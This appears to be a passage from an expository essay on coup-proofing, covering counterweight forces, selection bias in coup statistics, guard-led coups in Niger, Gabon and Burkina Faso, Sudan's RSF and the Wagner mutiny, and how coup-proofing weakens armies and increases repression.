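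More recently, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang tried to seize power in Gabon in January 2019. According to Jin, interior troops and the national gendarmerie, which normally answer to the interior minister, were crucial in stopping him. Jin uses the case to argue that civilian control of the interior ministry is a form of coup-proofing, because a serving officer as minister might have sided with the plotters.

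All sixteen cases are attempts, which biases the evidence. If a plotter gives up because he cannot contact the guard's officers, his plot never enters the sample, so blocked coordination seems less important than it is. But if blocked coordination stopped many plots, countries with counterweights should have fewer attempts. De Bruin's statistics show no such reduction, so her cases and statistics support each other on this point.

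The effective number of forces gives 20,000 customs officers the same weight as 20,000 guardsmen, so it is a poor guide to a ruler's safety if resistance is what matters.

### Endangered rulers divide more

Rulers do not create guards at random. If those in the most danger are the most likely to create them, an effective guard can look useless or even harmful. The following invented example has 200 rulers, half of them in danger and half fairly safe. A guard halves the yearly risk of a coup attempt for any ruler who has one.

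| | With a guard | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers in danger** | 80 rulers, 5% risk each | 20 rulers, 10% risk each |
| **Safer rulers** | 20 rulers, 1% risk each | 80 rulers, 2% risk each |
| **Average risk** | 4.2% | 3.6% |

To find out how guards affect the risk of a coup attempt, a researcher has to know how much danger each ruler was in and compare rulers in equal danger. If he compared only the averages, he would conclude that guards increase the risk.

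The economist Martin Gassebner and his co-authors tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran over three million versions of their model, each with a different combination of factors, to see which results held across them. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out as causes. Researchers can include all three in their models, but their findings do not always agree. Powell, for example, found no clear effect of growth on coup attempts.

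Danger that a ruler learns about privately is much harder to include in the analysis. Suppose he hears that a general has been holding late meetings and doubles his guard the next day. If the general attempts a coup a month later, the data will show a larger guard followed by an attempt. Jin compares each country with itself in other years, which accounts for lasting differences such as a history of military rule, but not for a recent rumour. De Bruin concedes that she cannot rule out this explanation for the attempts that follow the creation of a new force.

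There is direct evidence that dividing the security forces can be a result of coups as well as a cause. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) compares changes in counterbalancing in autocracies after a failed coup with changes over the same period in autocracies without one. Rulers who had survived a coup attempt increased counterbalancing more. The difference is moderate but statistically significant, and the study illustrates it with Sierra Leone and Turkey. It argues that a failed coup gives the ruler a good moment to divide his forces because the army is less able to retaliate.

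The error may therefore not run in the direction usually assumed. A country that has just had a coup attempt is likely to have another, so counterweights created then will look less effective than they are. But if rulers wait until the army is weak, as Sudduth argues they do with purges, counterweights will look more effective than they are, because the safety came from the army's weakness. Jin notes that researchers disagree about which is more common, so we cannot say whether the published estimates are too low or too high.

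### Plotters attempt only what looks feasible

Plotters choose when to strike, and this affects the success rate of coups. Suppose ten groups are plotting in a country without a guard. All ten attempt a coup, and five succeed. In a similar country with a strong guard, only two of the ten could succeed. If all ten tried, the success rate would be 20 per cent, and the guard's effect would be obvious. But suppose six groups see that they would fail and don't try. Two of the remaining four succeed, so the success rate is 50 per cent, the same as without a guard, even though the guard has prevented three successful coups.

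Powell tried to allow for this with a selection model. One equation estimates how likely each country is to have a coup attempt in a given year. A second estimates whether attempts succeed, with a correction from the first that adjusts for how likely each attempt was. The correction works best when at least one variable affects whether a coup is attempted but not whether it succeeds. Powell uses largely the same variables in both equations, so his correction rests mainly on statistical assumptions. In the notes under his results, he also describes them as logistic regressions, which would not include the correction.

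De Bruin and Powell's dissertation both find that counterweights mainly lower the success rate of coup attempts and leave the number of attempts about the same. Capozza's model predicts the opposite, which is what we would expect if plotters judged their chances well. One possible reason for the difference is that plotters misjudge the guard. They can count its tanks, but they have to guess whether its men will fight, and many may find out only once the shooting starts.

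Resentment could produce the same pattern. By the formula given earlier, plotters with as much to gain as to lose will act only if their chance of success is above one in two. Suppose a new guard takes the army's best equipment, and officers resent this so much that removing the ruler becomes worth twice as much to them. They will then act at any chance above one in three. Because the guard also makes success less likely, the number of attempts may stay the same while more of them fail.

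Part of the lower success rate would then come from angrier plotters accepting worse odds. The ruler would still benefit from each failure, but he would have provoked some of the attempts himself. Researchers cannot distinguish this from misjudgement using only statistics on attempts and outcomes, because both would produce the same figures. They would also need to know what the plotters expected, and few plotters can speak freely after a failed coup.

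### Time rather than safety

The political scientist Holger Albrecht is more sceptical about what rulers gain from coup-proofing. *The Myth of Coup-Proofing* (2015), which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that it gave rulers there more time in power but did not make them safe.

De Bruin's results suggest something similar. Suppose a ruler faces a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of removal is 5 per cent, and his chance of lasting twenty years is 36 per cent. If a counterweight cuts the success rate to one in four without reducing the number of attempts, his yearly risk falls to 2.5 per cent. His chance of lasting twenty years rises to 60 per cent, and his chance of lasting forty years is 36 per cent. The counterweight doubles the time he can expect to stay in power, but his yearly risk then stays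 at 2.5 per cent however long he rules.

In Powell's figures, the risk of a coup attempt falls steeply with each year that passes without one. Quiet years may themselves make a country safer, perhaps because officers stop thinking of a coup as a normal way to change the government. If so, a ruler who prevents attempts for long enough also gains some lasting safety. But the countries that go ten years without an attempt may just be the ones that were safer from the start.

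## When counterweights provoke coups, stage them or start wars

A ruler needs time to recruit, arm and train a counterweight, and the army watches him do so. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, which she thinks helps explain why more rulers do not create one. In a Hamilton College interview, *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, she attributes these attempts to resentment and anger within the armed forces.

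Officers may also attack while a new guard is still half-built, because their chances of success will be worse once it is complete. In Sudduth's model of purges, officers likewise attack at once if their chances are better now than they will be later. Even officers with no complaint about their pay may decide that they must act now or lose the chance of a coup permanently.

An example with invented figures shows how a new guard can endanger a ruler before it protects him. Suppose he faces a 5 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of removal is 2.5 per cent. He then founds a guard. In the first year the guard cannot yet fight and the chance of an attempt doubles to 10 per cent, so his risk of removal rises to 5 per cent. From the second year the chance of an attempt returns to 5 per cent but only one in four succeeds, so his risk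 falls to 1.25 per cent. His total risk over the first three years is about 7 per cent, the same as if he had done nothing, and he is better off only after that. If the guard had been ready to fight from the first day, his first-year risk would have stayed at 2.5 per cent, because an attempt would have been twice as likely but half as likely to succeed.

### Which new forces anger the army

According to The Strategy Bridge's account of De Bruin's book, new militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarised police forces have no statistically significant effect.

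This helps a little with the problem that endangered rulers both create more forces and face more coups. If that fully explained the link between new forces and coups, the link should be strongest for presidential guards, because a ruler who expects a coup has most use for a force at his palace. It could more easily explain the result for intelligence services, since a ruler may found one because he has heard of a plot, and the plotters may strike anyway. Militias are therefore better evidence that new forces provoke coups. But there are fewer cases of each type than of all types together, so a real effect of guards could have gone unnoticed.

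De Bruin also compares four rulers who created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard, Modibo Keïta of Mali built up a popular militia, and the army overthrew each of them. Fidel Castro of Cuba and Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power.

Nkrumah's guard regiment had Soviet weapons, while officers in the regular army complained that their men lacked proper uniforms and equipment. In February 1966, while he was on his way to Hanoi, soldiers and police took over the capital. The guard resisted at his official residence for some hours, as a counterweight is supposed to, but it was too weak to win and surrendered. Its privileges had helped to turn the army against Nkrumah.

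Castro did not have to fear an offended officer corps, because his guerrillas had defeated the old army. In 1959 he dissolved it and built a new one from his own followers, under his brother Raúl. He also armed a large popular militia, a kind of force associated with more coup attempts in De Bruin's statistics. Cuba's stability may therefore owe more to the new army than to the choice of police over guards.

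Sierra Leone is a better test, because Stevens kept the army he had inherited. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell, 2014) describes how Stevens gave his Internal Security Unit Cuban advisers, modern weapons and money, and eventually disarmed the regular forces. He held power for seventeen years and left peacefully. A police force may look less like a rival army than a guard regiment does, at least until it is too strong for the army to oppose.

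### Excluding an ethnic group

Officers who lose their careers because of their ethnic group have an even stronger motive for a coup than officers who envy a guard's equipment. The political scientist Kristen Harkness argues that many coups in Africa began when a ruler started turning a mixed army into one dominated by his own group. Officers from other groups can see that they will lose their posts, and some attempt a coup while they still command troops.

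The 1984 coup attempt in Cameroon fits her argument. President Paul Biya, a southerner, had succeeded Ahmadou Ahidjo, a northerner, and many of the palace guards were also northerners. In April, guardsmen tried to overthrow Biya, reportedly after he ordered their transfer. Loyal troops defeated them after several days of fighting.

Roessler found that African rulers who excluded rivals and their ethnic groups faced fewer coup attempts. This is compatible with Harkness's finding because Harkness describes the period in which the ruler is pushing a group out, and Roessler describes the period afterwards. A colonel who still has his regiment can use it to attack the palace. Once he has lost it, he has to go home, find weapons and recruit an army, and he may have to fight for years to reach the capital. Roessler also found that exclusion makes it easier for groups outside the state to mobilise,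 so the ruler lowers his risk of a coup but raises his risk of civil war.

Powell thinks Roessler may understate this effect. Dismissed soldiers know how to fight, so they should be more useful to a rebellion than dismissed officials. But Roessler's data record which ethnic groups had access to power, because reliable figures on purges of soldiers hardly exist. Uganda's president Milton Obote complained that even he did not know the size and composition of his army while Idi Amin led it.

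Dividing the forces may lead to civil conflict even if no group loses its place. Powell studied 49 African states from 1970 to 2000 and estimated the yearly chance of a new armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. He measured division by the effective number of forces and held other factors, such as income, population and terrain, at typical values. The last column below extends his estimates to twenty years, assuming the yearly risk stays the same.

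| Effective number of forces | Chance of a new conflict in one year | Chance of at least one in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 48% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 70% |

The lower rows describe very few countries, since an effective number of 4 requires at least four forces. Powell ran the analysis in seven ways and got nearly the same estimate each time. The estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold in four of them and only at the weaker 10 per cent threshold in the other three.

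Powell's explanation is that money and good soldiers go to the units that protect the ruler, and the ruler keeps those units at home. He writes that Mobutu would not send his best paramilitary troops to fight the invasions and rebellions that threatened Zaire. Rebels therefore faced the worse-trained regular army. But causation may also run the other way, because a ruler who expects a rebellion may raise militias to fight it, which also increases the effective number of forces.

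Some rulers may knowingly accept a higher risk of rebellion in exchange for a lower risk of a coup. A rebellion in a distant province threatens a president less than a conspiracy in his capital, and Powell suggests that some leaders are indifferent to rebels or even benefit from them. But the soldiers who have to fight the rebels may resent the war, which can renew the risk of a coup. Shortly before the March 2012 coup in Mali, soldiers complained openly that President Amadou Toumani Touré was using the war against the rebels to stay in power.

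### When a ruler can divide safely

If creating a new force provokes the army, a ruler should do it when the army is least able to respond. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* argues that the weeks after a failed coup are such a time.

Within two weeks of the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan and his government moved the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, from military control to the interior ministry. The generals might have resisted in an ordinary year, but many of them were in custody, and the rest could not object without looking like sympathisers. The government also disbanded the presidential guard regiment because some of its members had joined the plot.

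A ruler can learn more about his own officers from a failed coup than from a rebellion or a lone assassin's attempt, because a coup shows which colonels hesitated. But the opportunity to use that knowledge comes at a dangerous time, since a country that has just had one coup attempt is likely to have another. We also do not know whether the forces that rulers create after a failed coup provoke fewer attempts than those they create at other times.

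Rulers also look abroad to judge how much counterbalancing they need, since they can hardly find the right level by trial and error when an error may kill them. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, quote a count of what happened to West African leaders between 1960 and 2004 when they lost power or afterwards. Fourteen were killed, seventeen went into exile and twenty-one faced arrest.

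Böhmelt and colleagues tested whether rulers copy other rulers, using data on 145 states from 1976 to 2005. They considered two groups a ruler might copy, other non-democracies and other countries with coups in their past. Countries whose last coup attempts were close together in time count as closer peers. In simplified form, their model is

Nₜ = φNₜ₋₁ + ρPₜ₋₁ + other factors,

where N is the country's own effective number of forces, P is the average among its peers, and t is the year. The coefficient φ shows how far a country keeps the forces it had last year, and ρ how far it follows its peers.

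Other non-democracies turned out to have no clear influence once the model included both groups. Countries with a similar history of coups did have one, but it was very small. With that group alone in the model, ρ is about 0.01 and φ about 0.74. If every peer went from one force to two equal ones, the country's own number would rise by 0.01 in the next year and in the long run by

ρ / (1 − φ) = 0.0104 / 0.264 = 0.04.

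A country with a single army of 100,000 would reach that figure by moving 2,000 men into a separate guard. When the model includes both groups, the long-run effect is about 0.1, which corresponds to a guard of 5,000.

Whether the peers' coups had succeeded or failed made little difference. This gives reason to doubt that rulers learn much from one another about what works, since a ruler trying to learn should care a lot about which counterweights had stopped a coup. Other countries may supply the force as well as the example. Stevens's Cuban advisers came from a state that had faced the same problem ten years earlier.

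### Guards that overthrow their rulers

A ruler whose guard is strong enough to deter the army has to worry about the guard. Matthews found that a presidential guard normally makes it harder for plotters to capture the ruler. But if the guard itself turns against him, the hardest part of the coup is already done, because he lives in the area it controls.

President Bazoum was in that position in Niger on 26 July 2023. His guards shut him in his residence, and other units could not attack without risking his life. The next day the army's command announced its support for the guard, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces. The army was outside the guard's control and had the means to resist, but its commanders preferred to be on the same side as the guard, as Singh's coordination game would predict.

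Officers of Gabon's Republican Guard led both a failed coup and a successful one. In January 2019, Lieutenant Ondo Obiang seized a radio station with a few men, but his attempt collapsed within hours. On 30 August 2023, minutes after the electoral authority declared President Ali Bongo the winner of a disputed election, officers from several forces appeared on television and annulled the result. The guard's commander, General Brice Oligui Nguema, became head of state. Unlike Obiang, he had the whole guard behind him, and gendarmes and soldiers from the forces that might have stopped him joined his officers in the broadcast.

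The presidential guard's coup in Burkina Faso failed because the army did fight back. The Regiment of Presidential Security, with about 1,300 men, had protected President Blaise Compaoré until protesters drove him out in 2014. On 14 September 2015 a government commission recommended disbanding it. Two days later its men arrested the interim president and prime minister at a cabinet meeting, and on 17 September their former commander, General Gilbert Diendéré, declared himself head of state. Crowds protested and unions called a strike. Army units then marched on the capital from the provinces, and on 23 September the interim president returned to office. Diendéré had ruled for six days, and Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if it lasts at least seven.

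Both guards held their country's president, so his capture cannot explain why the coup in Niger succeeded and the one in Burkina Faso failed. Burkina Faso's guard was unpopular as a relic of the old regime, and the crowds gave army officers reason to think that others would also oppose it. In Niger, the army's command gave up within a day, before anyone could know how much opposition there was.

Burkina Faso's government dissolved the regiment on 25 September 2015. In 2022, regular army officers carried out two successful coups, in January and September. The main cause was probably the army's losses against jihadist rebels, but the country also no longer had a separate guard as strong as the regiment to stop the coups.

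The guard in Niger staged its coup after Bazoum decided to dismiss its commander, and the one in Burkina Faso did so when the commission wanted to abolish the regiment. A guard usually defends its ruler because it expects a new government to disband it. If the ruler himself is about to disband it, it has the same reason to fight him. In the earlier payoff table, loyalty to the ruler was worth 3 to the guard's commander, and a coup that ended in the guard's dissolution was worth −1. If the ruler plans to dissolve the guard, loyalty is also worth −1, and any coup that preserves the guard is better for the commander. A ruler who fears his guard is therefore in most danger when he acts against it.

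### Why two forces may fight on

Most coups end quickly because officers join the side that seems to be winning. If they cannot safely join it, the fighting may continue. *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin 2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. Even so, few coups lead to civil war. As a rough illustration, if there had been 100 civil wars since 1950, 25 would have grown out of failed coups, or about one in ten of the 246 failed attempts in Powell and Thyne's data for that period.

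De Bruin finds in her book that a coup attempt is more likely to escalate when the ruler has an armed counterweight. Resistance from another force defeats many coups, but it also turns some of them into wars. In her 2016 project, she expects escalation to be most likely where several independent forces are close to the centre of power. A ruler cannot easily avoid this risk, because a counterweight far from the capital would be no use to him.

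Two forces that would both lose men and equipment in a war should be able to agree on something better. Suppose control of the state is worth 100, each force has an even chance of winning, and each would suffer losses worth 15. Each can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so both would prefer to share power equally and get 50.

But a state with two armies will sooner or later try to merge them. Suppose the second force agrees to serve under the first, and its chance of winning a later fight falls to one in ten. Fighting would then bring it 10 − 15, or −5, so it could no longer credibly threaten to fight. If nobody can enforce the promise of 50, the first force could then leave it with nothing, so the second force does better to fight now, while it can still expect 35.

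The Strategy Bridge's reviewer points out that De Bruin concentrates on problems of this kind and says less about others, such as missing information, which probably matters a good deal here. A guard and an army that have never trained together know little about each other's quality, and each has reason to exaggerate its own strength, so both may go to war expecting a quick victory.

A counterweight makes war more likely only if it opposes the coup. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, which at the time of both had a separate armoured force outside the capital, under Elías Wessin y Wessin. The 1963 coup that removed President Juan Bosch was bloodless. Wessin was among the plotters, and no force of comparable strength resisted. An attempt to bring Bosch back in April 1965 became a civil war. Wessin fought the officers who wanted Bosch back, they handed out weapons to civilians,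 and within days the United States had landed troops.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Arab militias that Omar al-Bashir's government used against rebels in Darfur from 2003. In 2013 Bashir organised some of these militias into a new force under the intelligence service. The force's commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a militia leader known as Hemedti. A 2017 law formally made the RSF part of the armed forces, but the RSF kept its own command and answered to Bashir. He used it to fight rebels and to protect himself from his generals.

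Hemedti soon had money that did not come from the president. The RSF took over gold mines in Darfur, and Gulf states paid for its men to fight in Yemen. A counterweight is useful to a ruler because it depends on him, and this income made the RSF less dependent on the president each year.

In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF jointly removed Bashir, who had built the RSF to stop the army from staging a coup. Hemedti became deputy to the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and in October 2021 the two men overthrew the civilian-led government that had shared power with them.

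A framework agreement with civilian parties in December 2022 provided for the RSF to join the regular army. The army wanted this done in about two years, but the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. Hemedti had good reason to think he would lose his power as soon as his men took orders from Burhan, who had good reason to think that after ten years the RSF might be too strong to absorb.

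Fighting began on 15 April 2023 in Khartoum, where both forces had bases. Each side accused the other of firing first. The RSF held most of the capital until the army retook it in March 2025. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, after a siege of about eighteen months. The army then controlled the capital and most of the north and east, while the RSF controlled nearly all of Darfur, where it had set up a rival government. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

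The RSF no longer had a ruler to protect by the time the war began. Bashir had divided his forces for his own safety, and they stayed divided for years after he lost power. His successors inherited two armies and had no way to merge them that both commanders could trust.

### Wagner

The same kind of dispute set off the mutiny of the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, in June 2023. The defence ministry had ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow. It shot down several aircraft but met little resistance on the ground. That evening Prigozhin called off the mutiny in return for a promise of safety. He died in a plane crash two months later.

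Analysts disagree about whether President Putin meant Wagner to be a counterweight. Some think he encouraged its rivalry with the defence ministry so that no commander in the war against Ukraine became too strong. Others see Wagner as a deniable force for wars abroad, which depended on the ministry for ammunition and became a political danger only when it grew in Ukraine. The definition of a counterweight supports the second view, because Wagner's troops were in Africa and at the front, and could not have defended the Kremlin against a coup. Russia also hardly needed another counterweight. In the data that Böhmelt and colleagues use, its effective number of forces in 2000 was 4.58, the highest of any country in any year.

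Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and had no quarrel with Putin. If he meant it, his revolt was a mutiny under Powell and Thyne's definition, not a coup attempt. Putin still reacted much as rulers do after a failed coup. Within days, the head of the National Guard, an internal force that answers directly to the president, announced that the Guard would receive tanks and other heavy weapons.

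## What division costs in war and against crowds

Even a counterweight that never turns on its ruler takes money, weapons and good officers that the regular army could use against a foreign enemy. Powell (2014) points out in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that it also makes cooperation between units harder, which hinders field commanders as much as plotters.

### How precautions against coups weaken an army

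In an attack on a defended position, the artillery has to keep firing until the infantry are close, so that the defenders stay under cover, and then stop before it hits its own side. Units learn this timing by practising together, so a ruler who bans large exercises because they could hide a coup prevents them from learning it.

If officers must also ask headquarters before they move, a battalion that finds a gap in the enemy's line may get permission only after the enemy has closed it. If the ruler promotes officers for loyalty, those in the field and those at headquarters may be bad at their jobs. If officers hide bad news, headquarters will plan the next attack using false reports.

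Talmadge describes how an army behaves when its rulers want it to win conventional wars. It promotes on merit, trains realistically in small and large units, and lets commanders in the field decide quickly. Each unit has only one commander, and officers share information freely. She says North Vietnam, Israel and the United States come close to this. Because these practices are expensive, she expects them only in states that have a dangerous enemy or want territory, and whose rulers have little reason to fear a coup.

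South Vietnam had a dangerous enemy, but its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, also had reason to fear his own officers, because paratroopers had tried to overthrow him in 1960. He promoted officers for loyalty and told commanders to avoid heavy casualties, because he thought losses might turn the army against him. In January 1963, at the village of Ap Bac, about 350 communist guerrillas held off a South Vietnamese force about four times as large, which had armoured carriers and helicopters, and escaped during the night. The South Vietnamese lost about 80 dead and the guerrillas 18. Diem's measures had weakened his army, and they did not protect him from it. His generals overthrew and killed him ten months after the battle.

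North Vietnam's leaders also interfered in their army, through the Communist Party. Talmadge concludes that whether political interference ruins an army depends on what the interference is for.

### Casualties and lost wars

Pilster and Böhmelt studied battles in wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and concluded that the side with more coup-proofing does worse. They argue that coup-proofing leaves soldiers with poorer leadership, less initiative and less ability to coordinate. They measured battle results by casualty ratio, which is the enemy's losses divided by a side's own. Counting only deaths, South Vietnam's ratio at Ap Bac was 18/80, or about 0.2. Pilster and Böhmelt measured coup-proofing by the effective number of forces, and they compared each country with its opponent because neither gains an advantage if both have weakened themselves equally.

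The effective number is a rough measure of coup-proofing, because some states divide their forces for other reasons. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, gives the example of India, which has many separate forces but little danger of a coup. It needs heavy units against Pakistan and light, mobile ones against insurgents. If specialised forces like these fight well, studies that count them as coup-proofing will underestimate how much coup-proofing weakens forces in battle.

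In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge study who won wars, since a country can fight badly and still win. They find that states whose rulers engage in coup-proofing, or whose armies have a large role at home, are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even allowing for type of government and material strength. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, they asked thirteen questions about each country at the time of the war, such as whether an intelligence service watched the army and whether the army had repressed dissent in the previous five years.

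One of the thirteen questions is whether the country has ever had a military coup, which is a sign of danger rather than a precaution against it. Countries with a history of coups may lose wars because their states are weak in many ways. But a ruler who knows his army is weak will try to avoid wars he expects to lose, and those wars never enter the data, which makes the harm from division look smaller than it is.

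### Iraq relaxes its controls

Changes within one country give better evidence than comparisons between countries, because the country's wealth, culture and people stay much the same. Iraq is a useful example because it changed during its war with Iran. Saddam Hussein had designed the army of 1980 to prevent coups, and it could not win the war he started, according to the magazine War on the Rocks in its account of Talmadge's book.

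In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Persian Gulf, and Saddam had to consider that he might lose the war. He began to leave capable officers in command, allow large exercises and give field commanders more freedom. In April 1988, after months of rehearsal, Iraqi troops retook Faw in less than two days, and they won several more battles before the war ended that summer. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses captured documents and new histories of the war to argue that the army improved because Saddam had come to see Iran as a greater threat than a coup.

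Iran's exhaustion by 1988, Iraq's much larger force at Faw, and its use of chemical weapons could also explain the Iraqi victories. But Iraq had used chemical weapons since 1983 and had long had more tanks than Iran, without attacking nearly as well. The relaxed controls therefore probably made a real difference, though nobody can say how large.

Iraq's army failed again in June 2014, when perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took Mosul, a city that two Iraqi divisions were supposed to defend. The prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, had tied senior commanders to his office and kept an elite counterterrorism force under his direct control. In *Leader Survival Strategies*, Powell (2017) expects coup-proofing to help rebels mainly where the ruler is afraid to send his best units away from the capital to fight in the provinces. Corruption was also a major cause of the defeat in Mosul, because many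 soldiers on the payroll did not exist.

### Allies, special weapons and cheaper controls

Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that spending more on an army weakened by coup-proofing brings little return, so a ruler threatened by foreign enemies turns instead to alliances or to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests on worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 support this.

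Chemical weapons and foreign allies can both substitute for a strong army, which suits a ruler who distrusts his officers. A few hundred carefully chosen men can look after a chemical stockpile, which may deter an invader without large military exercises. An ally's troops have no part in local conspiracies, though the ally can leave or lose the strength to help. Syria had a large chemical arsenal and close ties first to the Soviet Union and later to Iran and Russia. But a country with powerful enemies has reasons to want allies and chemical weapons even if its ruler trusts his army, so some of the association between coup-proofing and these substitutes may come from the foreign threat instead.

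The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that some measures reduce the danger of a coup without much loss of fighting power. A battalion can still train with the artillery when its soldiers are well paid or a political officer listens for disloyal talk, but not when live ammunition is banned. Reiter's argument fits the case of North Vietnam, and it implies that averaging the effects of all coup-proofing measures on fighting power can mislead.

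The cheaper measures may also protect a ruler less, however. Political officers, for example, do little once a coup is under way.

### When a common enemy keeps a general loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, so he has little to gain from a coup if those enemies would soon defeat him. They therefore reject the idea, suggested by the guardianship dilemma, that a ruler is in most danger from his army when he needs it most.

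In their model, the ruler picks a general and gives him an army. The general then stages a coup or stays loyal, and whoever rules afterwards faces an enemy, which may be a foreign state or a rebel movement. Let S be the army's strength, meaning its resources multiplied by the general's competence, on a scale where the forces guarding the ruler have strength 1. Let T be the enemy's strength. A coup succeeds with probability S / (S + 1), and the army defeats the enemy with probability S / (S + T).

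Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and his present position is worth b, but he gets either only if the enemy loses. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. He stays loyal if

b × S / (S + T) ≥ [S / (S + 1)] × [S / (S + T)] − c.

In an invented example, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. S is 4, so a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

| Strength of the enemy | Chance that the army defeats him | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
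|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The general overthrows the ruler when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when the enemy is strong. A ruler with a weak enemy can still keep him loyal by giving him a smaller army. A stronger enemy lets the ruler arm the general more heavily. With these values, the strongest army the general will not use for a coup is about 2.2 when the enemy's strength is 4, 4 when it is 12, and 4.9 when it is 16. But the enemy's strength grows faster than this army's, so the army's chance of victory falls from 35 to 25 to 23 per cent.

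In this model, the ruler can always avoid a coup if he and the general both know how strong the enemy is. McMahon and Slantchev therefore trace coups to uncertainty. Generals often know more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler knows only that the enemy's strength is either 4 or 12. An army of 2.2 will be loyal in both cases, but an enemy of 12 would defeat it 85 per cent of the time. If he allows an army of 4 and the enemy is weak, the general will know this and stage a coup.

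McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that a ruler should always appoint the most competent general available and, if he fears that general, give him fewer resources, because competence costs the ruler nothing whereas tanks are expensive. They cite the fate of Saddam's senior officers after the war with Iran as support. But their model leaves out that victories win a general followers, which is Talmadge's reason for holding competent officers back.

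McMahon and Slantchev's model fits wars between states fairly well. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup falls during long interstate conflicts. Their explanation differs from the model's. They argue that war closes off many of the ways officers plot and carry out coups, for example by keeping the army at the front, far from the palace. Civil wars do not fit the model, because coup attempts are more common during them than in peacetime. The model treats rebels and foreign armies as the same kind of enemy, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

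### Soldiers who can do without the ruler

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general gets nothing if the enemy wins. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, thinks this is often untrue of rebellions and popular uprisings. The army can refuse to fight and let the outsiders win, and a competent army often survives the change of regime intact because the new government will need soldiers.

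Suppose the general in the example can stand aside and keep a position worth 0.15 to him under the new rulers. When the outsiders' strength is 4, he still prefers a coup. When it is 12 or 16, he was willing to stay loyal without this option, but now he does better by standing aside. A stronger threat therefore leads him to stand aside instead of staging a coup, but no longer makes him loyal. If the outsiders are revolutionaries who would shoot the officers or dissolve the army, standing aside is worth nothing to him, and he fights for the ruler as before.

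McMahon and Slantchev thus expect rulers to build stronger armies whenever they know they face a grave threat. Paine expects rulers to prefer competence only when the threat would destroy the whole ruling elite, including the officers. Against more moderate opponents, a ruler may prefer a less capable army of men nobody else would employ, even if a more capable army would be unlikely to stage a coup. Ethnic stacking gives him such men, though they may be too few and too badly trained to save him.

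### Forces that know less and kill more

The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that a ruler cannot organise his security services well against both coups and popular uprisings. To guard against a coup, he wants several rival services recruited from a narrow group he trusts. A single service that recruits widely would handle an uprising better, because its officers share information and know people in every community.

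Services that know little arrest and kill more people. In a district of 20,000 people where 100 are organising protests, a service with good informers might identify 50 of the organisers and arrest only them. A service that knows only that the organisers live in the district would have to arrest 10,000 people, half the population, to expect to catch 50. Greitens adds that men from a separate community have fewer ties to the people they arrest, and that rival services compete to show results. In Taiwan, state violence declined after Chiang Kai-shek brought competing agencies under his son's control in the 1950s. In the Philippines, it rose as Ferdinand Marcos divided his services and filled them with people close to him.

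Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, tested part of this argument with worldwide data on autocracies since the Second World War. Secret police, they reasoned, may reduce violence by frightening people into obedience or by identifying the few opponents whom the ruler wants to arrest. East Germany's Stasi had as many as one informer for every 89 citizens. Romania's Securitate had 42,187 informers in 1951 and about 450,000 in 1989. But secret police may also increase violence, because they use torture and detention to get information and need enemies to justify their budgets. During Stalin's terror, Soviet agents had to meet arrest quotas whatever their victims had done.

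The results show that physical repression is worse where secret police exist, especially where the agency is new or has rivals with similar tasks. Older agencies and those without rivals are not associated with more repression. The result for agencies with rivals supports Greitens's view of rivalry, but the result for new agencies is harder to interpret. Mehrl and Choulis think a new agency uses violence to build a reputation, but rulers are more likely to found secret police where protest is widespread, and they might have used more violence there anyway.

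### Whether soldiers join the crowd

A ruler can use violence only as long as his men are willing to carry it out. Defection covers both refusing orders and joining the opposition, though several studies count only soldiers who join the opposition. Defecting takes far less coordination than staging a coup, because a single company can change sides on its own, while coup plotters have to reach the centre of power.

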